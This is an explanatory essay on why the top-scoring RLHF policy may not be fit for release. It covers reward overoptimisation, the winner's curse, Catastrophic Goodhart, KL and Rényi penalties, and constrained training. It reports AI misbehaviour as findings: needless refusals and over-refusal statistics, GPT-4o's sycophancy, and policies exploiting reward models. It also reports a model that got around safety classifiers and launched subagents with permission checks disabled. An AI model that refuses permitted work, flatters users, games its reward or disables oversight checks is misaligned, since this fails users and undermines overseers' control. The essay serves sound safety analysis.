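# Why the highest-scoring AI policy may not be fit for release

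## What it means for a policy to be optimal, and what it means for it to be acceptable

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward for how good the action was, and becomes more likely to repeat highly rewarded actions. A policy is the rule that turns a situation into an action. In a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply, so the policy is in practice the trained model. Developers often compare policies by their average reward. The policy with the highest average may be unfit for release, even though it is the obvious candidate. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model three days after completing the rollout, because the update was sycophantic (it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests).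 According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's test results had generally looked good, and the users who tried it beforehand had seemed to like it.

### Policies and expected reward

Lambert uses a thermostat as an example in *Lecture 1* of his online course. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is positive while the room stays near its target. One policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. An engineer can write the thermostat's reward in one line. Nobody has done the same for "a helpful answer", though people can usually tell which of two answers is better.

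The expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is the average

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from the range $D$ of things that users ask, $y$ is a reply that the policy produces, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that reply. The average runs over replies as well as prompts because a language model picks its words partly at random. Developers can only estimate $J$: they take a sample of prompts, generate replies, score them and average the scores.

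### How human feedback produces a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a computer learns the reward from people's judgements because nobody can write it down. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard for some years. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word of text, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers.

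1. Demonstrations. Labellers wrote the kind of reply they were supposed to want from the model, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. This first model later serves as the reference policy.
2. Comparisons. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
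3. Reward model. A second network learned to predict the winners. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, the learned reward. Training treats the gap between two scores as the log odds of a win, so that $P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring reply.
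4. Optimisation. A copy of the reference policy writes replies to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The last step does not raise the learned reward without limit. In Lambert's notation, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

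The second term penalises the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimisation, which occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward after true quality (what the developer wants) has stopped improving.

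Labellers preferred the largest model trained this way to the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. But the same paper also gives reasons for caution about the learned reward. The labellers who supplied the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. The team also deliberately changed the labelling criteria, asking labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

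Training recipes have since expanded. According to Lambert's lecture, AI systems now supply much of the feedback, rewards that a program can check (such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem) became prominent in 2025, and training on long, multi-step tasks followed in 2026. OpenAI combines several reward signals and has to choose their relative weights. Anthropic still uses human comparisons, and its *System Card* (2026) for the Claude models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of its paid crowd workers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which still describes any reward that people or models have to judge.

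### Ranking policies and passing them

A policy is *statistically optimal* if its expected reward, as estimated from the available data, is the highest of all the policies under consideration. A *release criterion* is a condition that a policy must meet before the developer offers it to users, and a policy is *acceptable* if it meets every release criterion. Because optimality is a ranking and acceptability is a pass-or-fail test, one of ten bad policies will still rank first even if none is acceptable. In other cases, several policies may be acceptable.

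A learned reward is well suited to ranking, but it is a poor basis for a pass mark because the comparisons don't show when a reply becomes good enough to send to a user. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions of the formula in step 3, which depend only on the differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero themselves, by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

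*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases and found that similarly accurate agents can need different amounts of human review. A typical case involves deciding whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. When the researchers required each agent and a human reviewer together to reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Accuracy alone cannot predict this difference, because the amount of review depends on how easily a rule can pick out the wrong verdicts and send them to a person. Accuracy is a simpler measure than a learned reward, and the figures hold for one kind of work and one kind of review, but they show that an agent's rank can be a poor guide to its fitness for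 use.

### Two policies at a million conversations a day

Suppose a developer must choose between two policies for a service that handles a million conversations a day, with each conversation scored from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| | Average reward | Rate of severe failures | Severe failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Policy B | 0.78 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

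Expected reward puts A first, and it would do so even if every failed conversation scored zero. A hundred zeros among a million scores lower the average by at most 0.0001, and A leads by 0.02. To reverse the order the developer has to subtract an extra charge $c$ for each severe failure. A then scores $0.80 - 0.0001c$ and B scores $0.78 - 0.000001c$, so B wins only if

$$c > \frac{0.02}{0.000099} \approx 202$$

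Each day, A earns 20,000 more points than B and causes 99 more severe failures, which is again about 202 points per additional failure. A perfect conversation is worth one point, so B has the higher average only if a severe failure outweighs about 202 perfect conversations.

A developer could set a release criterion of no more than one severe failure in 100,000 conversations. A fails this criterion and B passes it, whatever the penalty per failure. If A's average rose to 0.99, the break-even penalty would rise to about 2,120 points. A developer using a penalty of 1,000 points per failure would then go back to A, but A would still fail the release criterion.

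In principle, the criterion could be replaced by a penalty in the reward, since anyone who picks B over A acts as if a severe failure carried a penalty of more than 202 points. Where people can quantify the harm, this may be the better method, because a fixed limit can sacrifice a large benefit for a tiny reduction in risk. But the right penalty is hard to estimate from the usual data. On the reward model's scale, a gap of ten points already means that a labeller would choose the worse reply about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a head-to-head comparison looks much the same whether the failure is ten points worse or two hundred. The failures would also be rare in training, where policy A would produce about three in 31,000 prompts with one reply to each.

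A's failure rate is plausible. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching subordinate agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (one in 10,000). This rate doesn't measure how severe the events were, and it counts completions, which are smaller units than conversations. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

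### Three causes of the gap

Three different faults can make the top-ranked policy unfit for release. They call for different repairs.

A policy can earn a high learned reward even though its true quality is lower than the score suggests. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives the example of long, confident replies that score well without being more helpful. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In overoptimisation, the model does get better at earning the learned reward, but that reward is an imperfect measure of quality. A developer who scores replies to new prompts with the same reward model can therefore catch overfitting but miss overoptimisation entirely, so checking for overoptimisation requires another measure of quality.

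*The estimate is right, but the average is the wrong test.* Policy A is an example. Even if every figure in the table were exact, the policy would still produce the hundred severe failures a day. Limiting their rate would help, but a more accurate reward model would not unless it also gave those failures the proper weight. An average can also hide who is harmed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default could not capture every preference. If a new policy suits 99% of them slightly better and the other 1%, five million people, much worse, the average may still rise.

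*The criteria omit something that matters.* A policy can then meet every criterion and still be unfit for release. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it shipped the GPT-4o update. Sometimes a developer leaves a property out because it is hard to measure. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether a reply was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the reply denigrated a protected class. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of how its models should behave, that rules for a model's conduct "often fail to anticipate every situation", and a list of release criteria has the same weakness.

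The causes can occur together. A reward that favours flattery does less harm if a release test measures flattery, and more if none does.

### Safe and too timid to use

A policy can also be safe but useless. One that refuses everything would pass any test that counts only harmful replies. Early chat models had a milder form of this problem. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asks how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a program, and the model declines, saying that harming processes is unethical.

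Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 openly available models refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. On a benchmark of borderline requests, Falcon3-7B complied with none of the harmful requests, so a criterion based only on safety would pass it with a perfect score, but it refused 9.47% of the harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.032), so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. For example, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had both error rates below 1%. The models tested are mostly small and older, and two other AI models graded the responses. The graders agreed well about needless refusals but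 much less well about harmful compliance, so the figures for needless refusals deserve more trust.

On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless replies with one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models, according to Anthropic, which suggests that a model can be cautious without losing so much usefulness. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately chose a wider safety margin in its cyber safeguards and accepted that they would block some benign uses. Release criteria meant to secure a useful product need a limit on needless refusals as well as limits on harm.

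### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical results hold wherever their assumptions do, but they don't show whether a particular chatbot meets those assumptions. Training experiments are better at establishing cause, because researchers can optimize a learned reward more strongly while holding everything else fixed. These experiments still need a measure of true quality, which is often another model or a small panel of people.

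Records from a policy already in use are plentiful and real, but they contain little about actions that the policy seldom took. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or backtests, and holds that an offline score alone is not evidence from production. Tests before release can also miss rare failures. A test of a thousand conversations with policy A would show no severe failure about nine times in ten, so any statement about such failures rests partly on extrapolation.

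Experiments with users show what people choose and how they react during the trial, which may differ from what serves them later. Withdrawn releases show failures under real conditions, but they have no comparison group and include only the failures that someone noticed and made public. A company's written release rules show what it has committed to checking. Outsiders can judge whether the company applied those rules, and whether the tests behind them could have caught a given fault, only from what the company publishes or what goes wrong.

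## Mathematical reasons why the highest-scoring policy can be a poor one

Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a chatbot, scores each on its own random sample of prompts, and keeps the version with the highest score. Each score equals the true average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. Each score is unbiased, but the highest is on average 1.54 points too high because the team has picked the version with the luckiest sample. With a hundred versions, the average error is 2.51 points. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, the highest and lowest of ten draws are 3.078 standard deviations apart on average. By symmetry, the highest is on average half that distance above the mean.

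### The best of many noisy scores

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect one of its names; it is also called the "winner's curse". The effect weakens as the candidates become easier to tell apart. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected table for a choice among three options, the winner looks 0.85 points too good when the options' true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one point apart, and 0.07 when they are three points apart. The chance of choosing the best option in these three cases is 33%, 73% and 98%.

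The bias distorts the winner's estimated quality more than it affects which version the team picks. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret, the true quality lost by not picking the best option, depends only on the option picked, not on its measured score. If ten versions are equally good, the regret is zero. But a release criterion compares the winner's score with a fixed threshold, so an inflated score can pass a version that should fail. If all ten versions truly score 79 and the threshold is 80, the winner's measured score will average 80.54, which is high enough to pass.

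When the candidates do differ, choosing the top score brings a real gain as well as an illusory one. Let their true qualities have standard deviation $s$ and the noise standard deviation $e$, both normal. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then real only in the proportion

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

With ten candidates and $s = e = 1$, the winner's expected score is 2.18 points above the average, but its expected true value is only 1.09 points above. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian adjustment, which in this case moves each score halfway towards the average.

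Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models. They let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions, and then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang also show that if every proposed change is equally harmful and the loop draws fresh questions each round, true performance drifts downwards while every accepted change looks like a gain. To correct for the bias, they score the starting and final instructions on 64 questions kept out of the selection, which removes it on average,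 although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

Fresh questions work here because each has a known answer. A team that judges a new policy with a fitted model of outcomes doesn't have that advantage. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which, by construction, no assignment rule could raise employment above random placement. The standard method fits a predictive model to past placements, finds the rule that the model rates best, and uses predictions to estimate the rule's benefit. It reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22 to 75%. (The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are false, and one of the teams behind those estimates has since produced new ones that don't rely on such a model.)

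Splitting the data, so that one model chooses the rule and another evaluates it, removes only the errors caused by noise in each half. Two models of the same kind can still share systematic errors. For example, fitting methods usually pull predictions towards a default where data are sparse, and both models will do this in the same places. Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on past data, past assignments were random and the evaluation uses a separate sample. The new rule makes decisions that were rare in the past, so the model's accuracy on past decisions is weak evidence of its accuracy on these.

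### Low test error and high regret

A reward model has the same weakness. Its developers test it on replies from some source, usually the reference policy. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which can include kinds of reply that hardly appeared in the test. This mismatch between the replies used to test the reward model and the replies it later scores is called distribution shift.

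Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a good test result protects against it. Write $r$ for the learned reward, $v$ for true quality and $T$ for the distribution of prompts and replies on which the reward model learns and takes its test. The test error is the average gap between the two, as a share of the full range of true quality:

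$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\left[\frac{|r(x,y)-v(x,y)|}{\text{range of } v}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Regret here runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. The distribution $T$ is *safe* for an error limit $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$ if every reward model that meets $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$, assuming that training finds a policy with the highest learned reward.

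The result has a reassuring half. If $T$ gives every possible prompt and reply some probability, then for any regret limit there is a test error small enough to guarantee it. The trouble is how small. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the bound in a summary of the paper that Fluri posted on the forum LessWrong is at best

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \min_{x,y} T(x,y)$$

and no better bound could be more than $\sqrt{2}$ times larger. The last factor is the probability of the rarest prompt and reply. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text), there are more than $10^{447}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-447}$. Keeping regret below 0.1 would then require a test error below $10^{-448}$. No reward model will achieve that, and no test could confirm it.

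The other half fixes the permitted error first, as a developer would in practice. If some bad policy gives replies that make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $T$, then $T$ is unsafe. The proof constructs a reward model that gives those replies the top score and scores everything else correctly. Suppose the permitted error is 1% and one style of harmful answer makes up 0.1% of the data. Even if the reward model is wrong by the whole range on all of these answers, its average error is only 0.1%, well within the limit. A policy that always answers in the harmful style then earns the highest learned reward.

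Fluri's example of such a style is a harmful answer with every space replaced by a cat emoji. A developer who thinks of this style can add examples of it to the data, but there are many others. If a hundred harmful styles have no replies in common, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, however the developer divides the data. No data distribution is then safe if the permitted error is 1%.

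Penalising distance from the reference policy gives only limited protection. A sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees that training with the penalty ends in lower regret than the reference policy had, provided the data cover every possibility and the reference policy leaves room for improvement under the penalised objective. But no fixed level of error is low enough to rule out high regret in every case. In the RLHF version of this result, the reward model learns from comparisons between the reference policy's replies. Fluri and colleagues assume that the reference policy gives every reply some probability, and that each prompt has a bad reply that it gives only very rarely. A reward model can then predict nearly all the comparisons correctly and still score the rare bad reply so highly that the trained policy adopts it despite the KL penalty. The comparisons do little to prevent this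 because the bad reply almost never appears in them, so even a huge error in its score changes almost none of the predictions.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model could pass the test and still lead to a poor policy. The results don't show how likely an actual training run is to produce such a reward model. According to Fluri's summary, neural networks often do better than the worst case, and the results are weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. I would not draw a stronger conclusion about any particular chatbot, but the results do show that a low test error alone can't guarantee that training will produce a good policy.

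### What the KL penalty does

The penalised objective from RLHF, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, has an exact solution, which makes it possible to see what the penalty can and cannot prevent. In the form that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give, the policy with the highest value is

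$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy and the second is never positive, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$.

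The solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, if one reply scores five points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 22,000. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a very small one concentrates it on the top-scoring replies.

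If the reward always lies between 0 and some maximum $B$, then $Z(x)$ is at least 1 and no reply can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. This guarantee may not be enough. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a severe failure that occurs once in a billion conversations under the reference policy could become as common as one in 45,000, which would not meet a release criterion of one in 100,000.

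If rewards have no maximum, whether a best policy exists depends on how fast high rewards become rare. $Z(x)$ is an average of exponentials, and it is infinite if extreme rewards are common enough. In that case there is no best policy, because the objective can rise without limit.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this case. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error, $r = v + \text{error}$, and examines how $v$ changes as training raises $r$.

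The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning the chance of very large values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive $t$, the chance of exceeding a threshold $M$ is greater than $e^{-tM}$ once $M$ is large enough. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which the chance of exceeding $M$ is $M^{-2}$ is heavy-tailed.

Take that last distribution for the error under the reference policy, and let true quality lie between 0 and 1. Now alter the policy so that a small fraction $a$ of its replies come from those with errors above $M$, leaving the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The KL divergence is

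$$a \log\frac{a}{M^{-2}} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-M^{-2}}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Counting each of these errors as exactly $M$, which understates them, gives the following.

| Error threshold $M$ | Chance under the reference policy | Share under the new policy | Reward added | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.128 nats |
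| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 nats |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.003 nats |

The reward grows while the KL divergence shrinks. Generating two replies and keeping the higher-scoring one gives a KL divergence of about 0.19 nats, more than any row of the table. Average true quality barely changes. In the first row, only 1% of replies change, so the average can rise or fall by at most about 0.01. As $M$ increases further, the added reward keeps growing as $\sqrt{M}$ and the KL divergence falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same is possible for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, however strong the KL penalty.

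When the error has light tails, raising its average by a large amount requires a large KL divergence. If the error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a KL divergence of 0.128 nats could raise its average by at most about half a point.

When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimising the learned reward also improves true quality. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The exponential formula then raises the average of each by $1/\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the learned reward rises by four points and true quality by two. Half of the gain in learned reward is real, the same fraction as in the choice among noisy candidates. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that average true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality and error are independent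 and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit and the reward varies continuously.

That theorem relies heavily on the assumption that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and is never heavy-tailed, yet the gain still disappears. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For replies within one point of average quality, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and for all others it is exactly zero. Selecting for extremely high rewards then yields almost entirely middling replies with large positive errors, because these outnumber replies of extreme quality. As the reward threshold rises, the average quality of the selected replies falls back to that of the reference policy.

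### How far the result reaches

The theorem shows that bad policies with high rewards and low KL divergence exist, but not that training would find one. In the first row of the table, the reference policy gives a reply with a large enough error for such a policy once in 100 million attempts. A run of the size that Ouyang and colleagues used, with one reply to each of 31,000 prompts, would have about one chance in 3,000 of producing even one such reply. However, it would produce about three replies with errors above 100, and training would reinforce those. If replies with moderate errors resemble replies with enormous ones, the policy might gradually move from one to the other, but the theorem doesn't show whether this would happen.

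Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both grow during training, in which case true quality could still improve. They are more pessimistic about cases where developers cap the divergence at a fixed value. They argue that once the reward is large, a policy can gain more reward by making its exploits more extreme than by answering better, so quality would probably end near the reference policy's level. They base this argument on a toy model and don't present it as a theorem.

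The evidence on real reward models mostly suggests light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, the larger of which was Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were less clear, but still consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a far worse trade-off than any in the table.

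These tests provide decent evidence about the bulk of the distribution but weak evidence about its extremes. A sample of 16,000 would almost certainly miss a tail that only matters at probabilities of one in 100 million. The tests also measured the reward, not its error, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. Finally, a model with a finite input length has a highest possible score, so its tail must end, and the theorem is a useful guide only if scores can get very large before that point.

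Zhang and colleagues also report that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They found heavier tails when they trained a small model to exploit a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, by passing it raw tokens without the prompt. The attack is artificial, and the result describes the tail under a policy already trained to exploit the reward model, whereas the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy. Still, it shows that light tails in a sample of ordinary replies don't guarantee light tails in the replies that optimisation produces. Companies' own reward models may behave differently from the open ones in either study.

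Even with light tails, a higher score may not mean a better policy. Training experiments have found that true quality can fall as the learned reward rises. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in light-tailed models this happens because error and quality are not independent. The features that earn an undeserved score may be ones that people dislike.

A developer can respond to heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range. This removes the unlimited gains in the table, but a harmful reply can still win if it scores at the top of the range. Limiting the reward can also distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, which would receive the same reward for a very large loss as for an even larger one.

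Zhang and colleagues propose changing the penalty instead. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become. Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of the average, so a few enormous increases dominate it. For the three policies in the table it is about 9, 14 and 18 nats, so it rises as the KL divergence falls. Their guarantee assumes tails that shrink faster than any power of $M$, so it doesn't formally cover the table's distribution. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties. The stronger model's scores are only a proxy for true quality, and the policy had just 1.5 billion parameters.

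### Optimising a lower bound

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from fixed records without trying out new actions, has a more general remedy. Its usual name is pessimism. Instead of maximising the estimated value $\hat V(\pi)$ of a policy, the developer maximises

$$\hat V(\pi) - b(\pi)$$

where $b(\pi)$ is a margin for error that widens where the records are thin. Bastani and colleagues list several methods that maximise a conservative lower bound of this kind.

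If the margin is valid for every policy, so that the true value $V(\pi)$ never differs from the estimate by more than $b(\pi)$, a short argument limits the damage. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound and $\pi^\circ$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^\circ) - b(\pi^\circ) \;\ge\; V(\pi^\circ) - 2\,b(\pi^\circ)$$

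The loss is at most twice the margin for the best policy, so the records need to cover good behaviour well but not every kind of bad behaviour. Covering every kind of bad behaviour was the impossible requirement in the results on test error.

Suppose a familiar way of answering has an average score of 0.70 over 10,000 records, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error is 0.005. A hundred unfamiliar alternatives each have a true average of 0.60 but only 25 records, so their standard errors are 0.1. The highest measured average among the hundred will be about 0.85, or 2.5 standard errors above the true value. A developer who picks the highest average will choose that alternative and lose 0.10 points per conversation on average. Subtracting two standard errors from each score gives 0.69 for the familiar answer and about 0.65 for the apparent winner, so the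 developer usually keeps the familiar one.

A margin of two standard errors is too small for a hundred candidates. About one time in six, at least one of them will still come out ahead by luck. The margin has to be about 3.3 standard errors to hold for all hundred at once with 95% confidence.

Either margin can rule out a good option that has few records. Suppose one unfamiliar alternative is worth 0.80 and its records average exactly that. It would need 83 records to beat the familiar answer under the narrower margin and about 200 under the wider one. With only 25, it loses under both, and the developer forgoes 0.10 in every conversation. More records would correct the mistake, but a policy that never tries the alternative won't produce any. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats a similar trade-off as a choice for the developer, and computes policies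 that give up some expected value for stronger statistical evidence that they beat the existing one.

The argument also depends on the margin being large enough to cover the actual error. Standard errors measure noise, and they shrink as records accumulate even if every record contains the same mistake. A reward model that consistently overrates confident answers will have a narrow margin around the wrong value. The KL penalty can serve as a crude margin, since it penalizes a policy for moving away from the reference policy, but the table shows that the penalty may be small even when the error is very large.

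Even a perfect margin only guards against overestimating a policy's average value. If a developer knew that the average values of policies A and B were exactly 0.80 and 0.78, both margins would be zero, and pessimism would choose A despite its hundred severe failures a day.

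## How requirements beyond average reward are stated and tested

If the developer compares only average rewards, policy A ranks above policy B despite its hundred severe failures a day. To rule out policy A, the developer has to state a separate requirement about harm, then judge from a limited number of test replies whether a trained model meets it. The usual starting point is a cost $c(x,y)$, a number that is higher the more harm reply $y$ does in answer to prompt $x$.

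### Three ways to limit bad outcomes

An *expected-cost constraint* limits the average cost. The developer looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i(x,y)] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

with a separate cost $c_i$ and limit $d_i$ for each requirement, such as toxic language or leaks of private data. A policy that exceeds any limit is out, however high its reward. Guardrail metrics in advertising work on the same principle.

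A *limit on the probability of a bad outcome* requires that $P(c(x,y) \ge t) \le p$. It restricts how often $c(x,y)$ reaches or exceeds the cutoff $t$, but not by how much. The criterion of at most one severe failure in 100,000 conversations was such a limit.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst few per cent of outcomes. For costs, the CVaR of the worst 1% is the average of the highest 1% of costs, and the value at risk is the cost at which that 1% begins. For rewards, CVaR averages the lowest values instead. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of replies rather than of all replies.

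The three measures can disagree about the same two policies. Suppose each policy writes 1,000 replies, with these invented costs:

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with cost 0 | 780 | 997 |
| Replies with cost 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Replies with cost 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Replies with cost 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Average cost | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of replies costing 10 or more | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% | 10 | 30 |

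D is better on average cost and on the probability of a bad outcome, but C is better on CVaR. If C's 200 minor lapses were assigned zero cost, its average would fall to 0.20, and only the probability limit would still favour D. The cutoffs also affect the comparison. If only replies costing 100 or more count as bad, C has none. If CVaR covers the worst 20% of replies instead of the worst 1%, D does better, with 1.5 to C's 1.9. Each choice depends on whether many moderate harms are worse than a few severe ones, and the developer has to judge that before any of the statistics are useful.

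CVaR can also dilute very rare failures. In a million conversations with policy A, the worst 1% is 10,000, and only 100 of those are severe failures. Narrowing the tail to the worst one in 10,000 would isolate those failures, but a test of 10,000 replies would then have only one reply to average.

A developer might prefer to require that every possible reply stay within the cost limit. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), this is hard to achieve with neural networks, and limiting only the expected cost makes training feasible. A policy can then pass even if some replies far exceed the limit. For example, if harmless replies have negative costs and the limit is zero, a policy that gives 99 replies at −5 and one at +400 passes because its average cost is −0.95.

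### Training under a constraint

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, brought the expected-cost constraint into RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, a single reward model learns whatever balance the labellers strike between help and harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) explain how Safe RLHF separates the two in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Labellers compare replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons. Training then maximises the average learned reward while trying to keep the average learned cost at or below zero.

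Gradient methods can't easily handle a hard limit, so the algorithm turns it into a price that changes during training. In the form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\,\right]$$

where $d$ is the limit and $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. A simple update rule adds to $\lambda$ a small multiple of the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. With $\lambda = 2$, a multiple of 0.1 and an average three points over the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 2.3, and the policy has more reason to avoid costly replies. When the average is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, but never below zero.

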